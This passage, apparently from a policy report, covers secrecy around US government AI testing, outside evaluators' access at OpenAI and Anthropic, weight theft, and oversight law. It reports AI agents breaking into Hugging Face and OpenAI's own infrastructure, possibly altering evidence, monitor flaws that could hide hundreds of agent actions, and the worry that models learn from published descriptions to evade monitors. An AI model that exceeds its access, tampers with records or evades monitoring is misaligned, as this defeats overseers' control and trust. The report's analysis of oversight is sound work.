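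Exemption 5 fits the framework less well. The document dates from the day before the deadline, so it is either the final text or very close to it, and the privilege for deliberations does not normally cover a decision that officials have already made. The exemption also applies only to documents that stay inside the government. In a 2001 water rights case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that it did not cover papers that Native American tribes had exchanged with the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI companies also have their own interests, so if the White House gave them this same text, Protect Democracy has a good argument that the exemption no longer applies.

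The privilege for presidential communications may be the government's best answer, because it can cover an entire final document. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* notes that courts have treated it as harder to overcome than other privileges. The article also reports that in a separate suit over a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the claims about deliberation and lawyers' advice but was still considering the presidential one. The privilege has limits, however. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the White House had circulated it widely as a policy for agencies to follow.

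### An unclassified document under Exemption 1

The executive order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not apply that word to the framework. In August, an official referred to the framework as unclassified. By the end of October, the government was withholding it, partly under an exemption that applies only to classified information.

Several explanations could fit these facts. The framework might contain a few classified lines, perhaps a threshold or a description of the secure environment, in an otherwise unclassified document. The official in August might have been speaking loosely, or about a version prepared for companies. Or someone might have classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it. The general rules on classification allow this for information the government has never officially released, but only document by document, and a senior official has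 to take part personally or direct the work.

The August meeting makes it less likely that the whole document was classified from the start. Officials can't show classified papers to people without clearances, and some of the invited company staff probably had none. If the whole document was classified in July, then either everyone in the meeting was cleared, they saw something else, or officials broke the rules. The partner messages raise a similar problem, because an agency has to send classified information to a company through an approved secure system, and ordinary email is not one.

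The letter's phrase "grave damage" is not the standard for any of the three classification levels. It may be shorthand for the "exceptionally grave" damage that defines Top Secret, which would make the company previews even harder to explain.

If only some lines are classified, the law requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. The letter says the agency could separate nothing. That is hard to believe on secrecy grounds alone, because the index disclosed the document's title and Axios had described several of its provisions without any reported harm. It makes more sense if the government is really relying on the presidential privilege, which can cover an entire document. In that case, the national security claim adds weight to the refusal but provides little of the justification for it, as may have been true of the Air Force's military secrecy claim in *Reynolds*.

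The government can clear up whether the framework is classified without revealing its contents. It would have to say who classified the document, when and at what level. Agencies usually give these details in a sworn statement when they ask a judge to uphold a withholding under Exemption 1.

### The testing centre that stopped publishing

While the White House withheld its rules, the government's civilian AI testing centre also stopped publishing its research. The small Commerce Department centre, which tests AI models for safety, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reported the halt in publishing on November 8 and said that the centre had no permanent leader. Two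 former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

The centre was never a strong overseer. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April it lost a new director within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models but, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the results.

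Still, it had shown that a government tester could publish results while keeping some of its test questions private. In 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, using both public and unpublished benchmarks. Readers learned how the models had performed but could not train a model on the hidden questions. The NSA could similarly report at least how many models it had tested on its classified benchmark and how many had crossed the threshold.

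In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press reported no claim that publishing them would leak secrets, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. The critics it quoted feared that officials might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more of both, which suggests that at least one large developer did not see a stronger public tester as a threat.

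The informal reporting line matters for oversight even if nobody ever changes a finding. The Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses the centre, advised on the framework's design, but the order does not list it among the agencies that the NSA director consults about the threshold. Published tests from the centre would have given outsiders something to compare with the NSA's secret judgements. They have much less if the centre stops publishing and answers to the White House, because the White House also helps to run the reviews.

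### The court and Congress in late 2026

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions the government claimed in the court papers it reviewed in early November. If the parties don't settle, a judge will have to decide whether each exemption applies. The judge can first read the records privately, including the framework, which is only seven pages long. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court discouraged this kind of private review when the government claims the state secrets privilege.

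Congress could also refuse to renew the cybersecurity act until it has seen the terms, since the administration has said that GOLD EAGLE depends on the act. That would put pressure on the White House, but it would also weaken protection for companies that share warnings about attacks. The House added a ten-year extension of the act to its version of the annual defence bill, while the Senate passed a stopgap that would keep the act in force until December 11. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, said he would not let a longer renewal advance without unrelated policy changes.

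The Congressional Research Service set out a larger choice between keeping reviews voluntary and requiring tests for some models before release. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require certain evaluations. Democrats will have more power to demand documents when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but the promised investigations described in the CBS News report on the presidential jet concern the jet and Trump's library.

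On December 3 the White House published details of a separate voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the six companies that attended a meeting about it (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), the safeguards they had promised, and their deadlines for putting them in place. The administration named the participants and published the terms of that accord, but continued to withhold both for the pre-release reviews.

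## Outside evaluators at AI companies

The companies that signed the White House accord also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Most of the models, code and records these evaluators want to see are secret only because a company says so. The company also usually chooses the evaluators, decides what they may see and has a say in what they publish.

### Company secrets

An AI company has four main kinds of information to protect. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the company's safeguards. Training methods could help a rival build a similar model more cheaply. Details of unreleased capabilities show what the company will sell next and sometimes what a criminal could do with it. Customers expect the company to keep their data private.

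State classification covers very little of what AI companies keep secret. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can show a trade secret to an evaluator without losing that protection if the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement. Everything else is security policy, the company's own rules about devices, rooms and passwords. A manager who tells an evaluator that "security policy doesn't allow it" is citing a rule the company made and could change.

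Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. A leak of the commercial information would mainly hurt Anthropic rather than the public. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a source told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training may be both a trade secret and the reason the model misbehaves.

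### Theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, is the best-known early study of the threat of weight theft. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The lowest would stop amateurs, and the highest would stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

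RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" advises companies to give fewer people access to the weights, and a manager could cite that advice to exclude outside evaluators. But the report's third security level is supposed to withstand a disloyal insider. A company that claims to meet that level can't easily argue that a few supervised evaluators would put the weights at risk.

By 2026 the threat had grown. Stolen weights had become more useful to criminals because models were better at hacking, and Anthropic had reported a large jump in this ability in its Mythos model before releasing it. Rivals had also found ways to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. RAND had considered only human attackers, but in July 2026 OpenAI's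 own agents compromised parts of the company's infrastructure.

How much an evaluator adds to this threat depends on the kind of access.

| Access | Does it expose the weights? | What else could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the model questions | No | Some of its abilities, if somebody collects enough answers |
| Reading its reasoning as it works | No | Hints about training methods, and better material for copying |
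| Reading code and training records on company computers | Not directly | Methods that a visitor could memorise |
| Studying its internal activity | Only if the tools let the visitor read or copy the weights | Details of its design |
| Receiving a copy of the model | Yes | Everything the weights can do |

The size of the weights also protects them. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the company limits outgoing traffic from its secure computers to 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights out would take about 116 days. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025 for this reason. But a training method may fit in a single sentence, which an evaluator could remember.

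Fear of weight theft is therefore a poor reason to stop someone from reading documents in a company's office, but fear of losing a training method is a better one. That seems to have been the main worry in the 2026 negotiations. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Reuters reported that companies thought evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals.

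Evaluators can also make a company more secure. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two unknown flaws and built an attack on them that worked about half the time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

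### Models that only employees use

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about its failures. A model that only employees use gets none of this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that such a model may also be more dangerous than the public version, because companies often remove safeguards for their own researchers and may let an internal model change experimental code or start training runs. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind most of that incident was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

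Kwon and Casper examined European and American rules adopted or proposed in 2025 and found three gaps. Some rules don't make clear whether they apply to internal use. Many require checks at set times, although an internal model can change every day. And regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist, so they may not know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrasted this with nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site.

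Charnock and colleagues proposed what companies should disclose about these models, and to whom. In general, they wanted the public to get summaries or redacted reports, and auditors and regulators to get the sensitive details through secure channels. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements. For two of their four categories, the division would look like this:

| Subject | Public | Auditors or regulators |
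|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first; a rough measure of the computing power spent on internal use | Exact computing figures; how the model is related to released ones, before the public learns this |
| Use | Broad kinds of task, such as coding or producing training data | Which parts of the training process the model works on, and how much autonomy it has |

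The other categories are safety measures and governance. A company would report how it monitors its internal models, whether it has tried to fool the monitors, which uses it forbids and roughly how many employees have access.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that publishing details of the safeguards could help someone evade them. The adversary might be the AI itself, which is unusual for a leak threat model, because a later model could learn from the published description how its monitors work. That is a good reason to give the details only to auditors. They also conceded that no form of confidentiality can remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it learns. State secrecy rules forbid officials to classify something just to prevent embarrassment, but a company's security policy has no such limit unless the company adds one.

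A similar division between public and private reports has worked on a small scale. For a risk report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their secrets appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control over it.

### Six days at OpenAI

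On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face about two weeks earlier. METR sent two employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms in detail.

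OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already recommended for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also chose the period the questions would cover, June 26 to July 13. The investigators did not examine what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems afterwards, whether the safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI was investigating and fixing the problem, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

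The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and the company invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. By the end they had about 1,300 records, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and had substantially revised their findings.

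The investigators also needed enough computing power, because many of the records were far too long for a person to read and they used OpenAI's own AI to analyse them. By the last visit, the company had raised their per-minute text limit tenfold. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's AI worth about $400,000.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires. The August investigation met only some of these requirements.

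| What METR says investigators need | What they got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One public model, but not the internal one behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records | Records covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreed questions did not cover training |

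OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it also prevented anyone outside the company from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. The company said the records were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was false. They could not rule out that agents had altered some of the evidence. They also warned that the AI they used for the analysis had made mistakes, that they had probably missed some of them, and that they could not be sure the AI was honest. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same public model.

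OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR attributed several of the cuts to intellectual property, including figures on the amount of data, some background on how the company had trained the internal model, and part of one agent's name. The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. These cuts mostly protected OpenAI's commercial interests, and METR did not list the risk of a foreign government learning something among the reasons for them.

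METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the cuts METR had marked. Readers learn much more from that statement than they would from unexplained redactions. But OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its findings, but evaluators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to soften how they present them.

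One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can demand evidence and writes its own conclusions. AI investigators would need a law to give them the same powers, and such a law would also have removed METR's worry about being invited back.

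### Employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control during negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models.

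Under this agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

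OpenAI had tried a version of embedded evaluation before Altman's promise. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers worked under escort, on computers that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

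On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four groups may see some of what the company's researchers see, including source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to oversight.

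Apollo published its terms in some detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them and concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. The four sets of terms for METR, Redwood and Apollo differ mainly in how freely evaluators can talk, both to staff and to the public:

| Evaluation | People and time | Contact with staff | What the company may redact | May evaluators discuss the redactions? |
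|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Nine researchers | Any non-public information | Yes, in agreed wording, with a general statement about the rest |
| Monitoring pilot, at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Anthropic promised ongoing access | As with a colleague, except on listed subjects | Narrow categories set in advance | Yes, including whether they were justified |
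| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be wrong or repeating a rumour. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but readers might then infer that the claim is true, much as they would if an agency gave a Glomar response to only one question.

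Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four OpenAI groups can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI would have some reason to limit access to Slack, since it could contain customer data and legal advice, but a company could exclude channels with such material and let evaluators search the rest.

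Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The access may be similar, but METR doesn't have the examiners' authority, since a bank can't dismiss them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objected that METR has no power over Anthropic that the company can't take away. Gyges wrote a month before the terms came out, and METR's right to criticise redactions answers part of the objection. Even the nuclear safety board, which has a legal right of access, has had trouble getting into meetings. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

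### State laws and people who speak up

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and describe the risks of new models. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

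This works somewhat like a Vaughn index. For example, a reader of the public version learns that the company removed a passage about security, and can ask why a section on staffing needed to be removed too. The five-year rule lets an investigator later compare the company's reason with what it removed. The rule does not apply to an evaluator's report, so the redactions in the pilot at OpenAI could lawfully stay private.

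SB 53 also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. As Kwon and Casper pointed out, these go to the state confidentially, without the underlying test data, and nobody independent has to verify them. Illinois's audit law addresses this weakness more directly. But an auditor with a legal right to enter could still face terms like those of the monitoring pilot unless the rules also specify what the auditor may read and publish.

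State officials can also demand information that companies never agreed to share. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can contest this allegation in court, but the allegation concerns a possible pattern, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. A judge can order OpenAI to produce evidence and still keep trade secrets out of the public record.

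Employees may know about problems that nobody thinks to ask about. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can write its rules so that an unapproved conversation with an evaluator counts as mishandling information. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

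SB 53 would probably not have protected such a conversation. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. An OpenAI employee with a serious safety concern may therefore have more legal protection when calling the attorney general than when talking to an on-site evaluator. Under Apollo's terms, if an unapproved employee approaches its team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

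Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and keep them informed about the response. That may be enough to get a fault fixed, but the work's managers still control the investigation. New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper.

### Nuclear secrets and Claude

Sometimes the outside evaluator also has secrets. Anthropic wanted to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon, but the information needed to identify dangerous answers is classified. NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, has that information. In April 2024, its experts began testing Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where they could ask classified questions.

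NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. NNSA prepared a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic used the list to write about 300 artificial prompts and tested the classifier on them. This let them work together without NNSA having to hand over weapon designs or Anthropic its customers' conversations.

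Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the weapons questions in this test and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. But the test was small. If about half of the prompts were harmless, the classifier could wrongly flag up to 2% of harmless conversations and still have a reasonable chance of getting all 150 harmless prompts right. Across millions of real conversations, that error rate would wrongly flag many students and engineers. Anthropic had by then started using the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, where it could measure the error rate better.

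Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told Wired that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any during red-teaming would not show that NNSA's questions were thorough. An outsider can't settle this without knowing both what the agency asked and what Anthropic used to train the model. NNSA could let a cleared reviewer see the questions, and Anthropic could let the same person search the training data.
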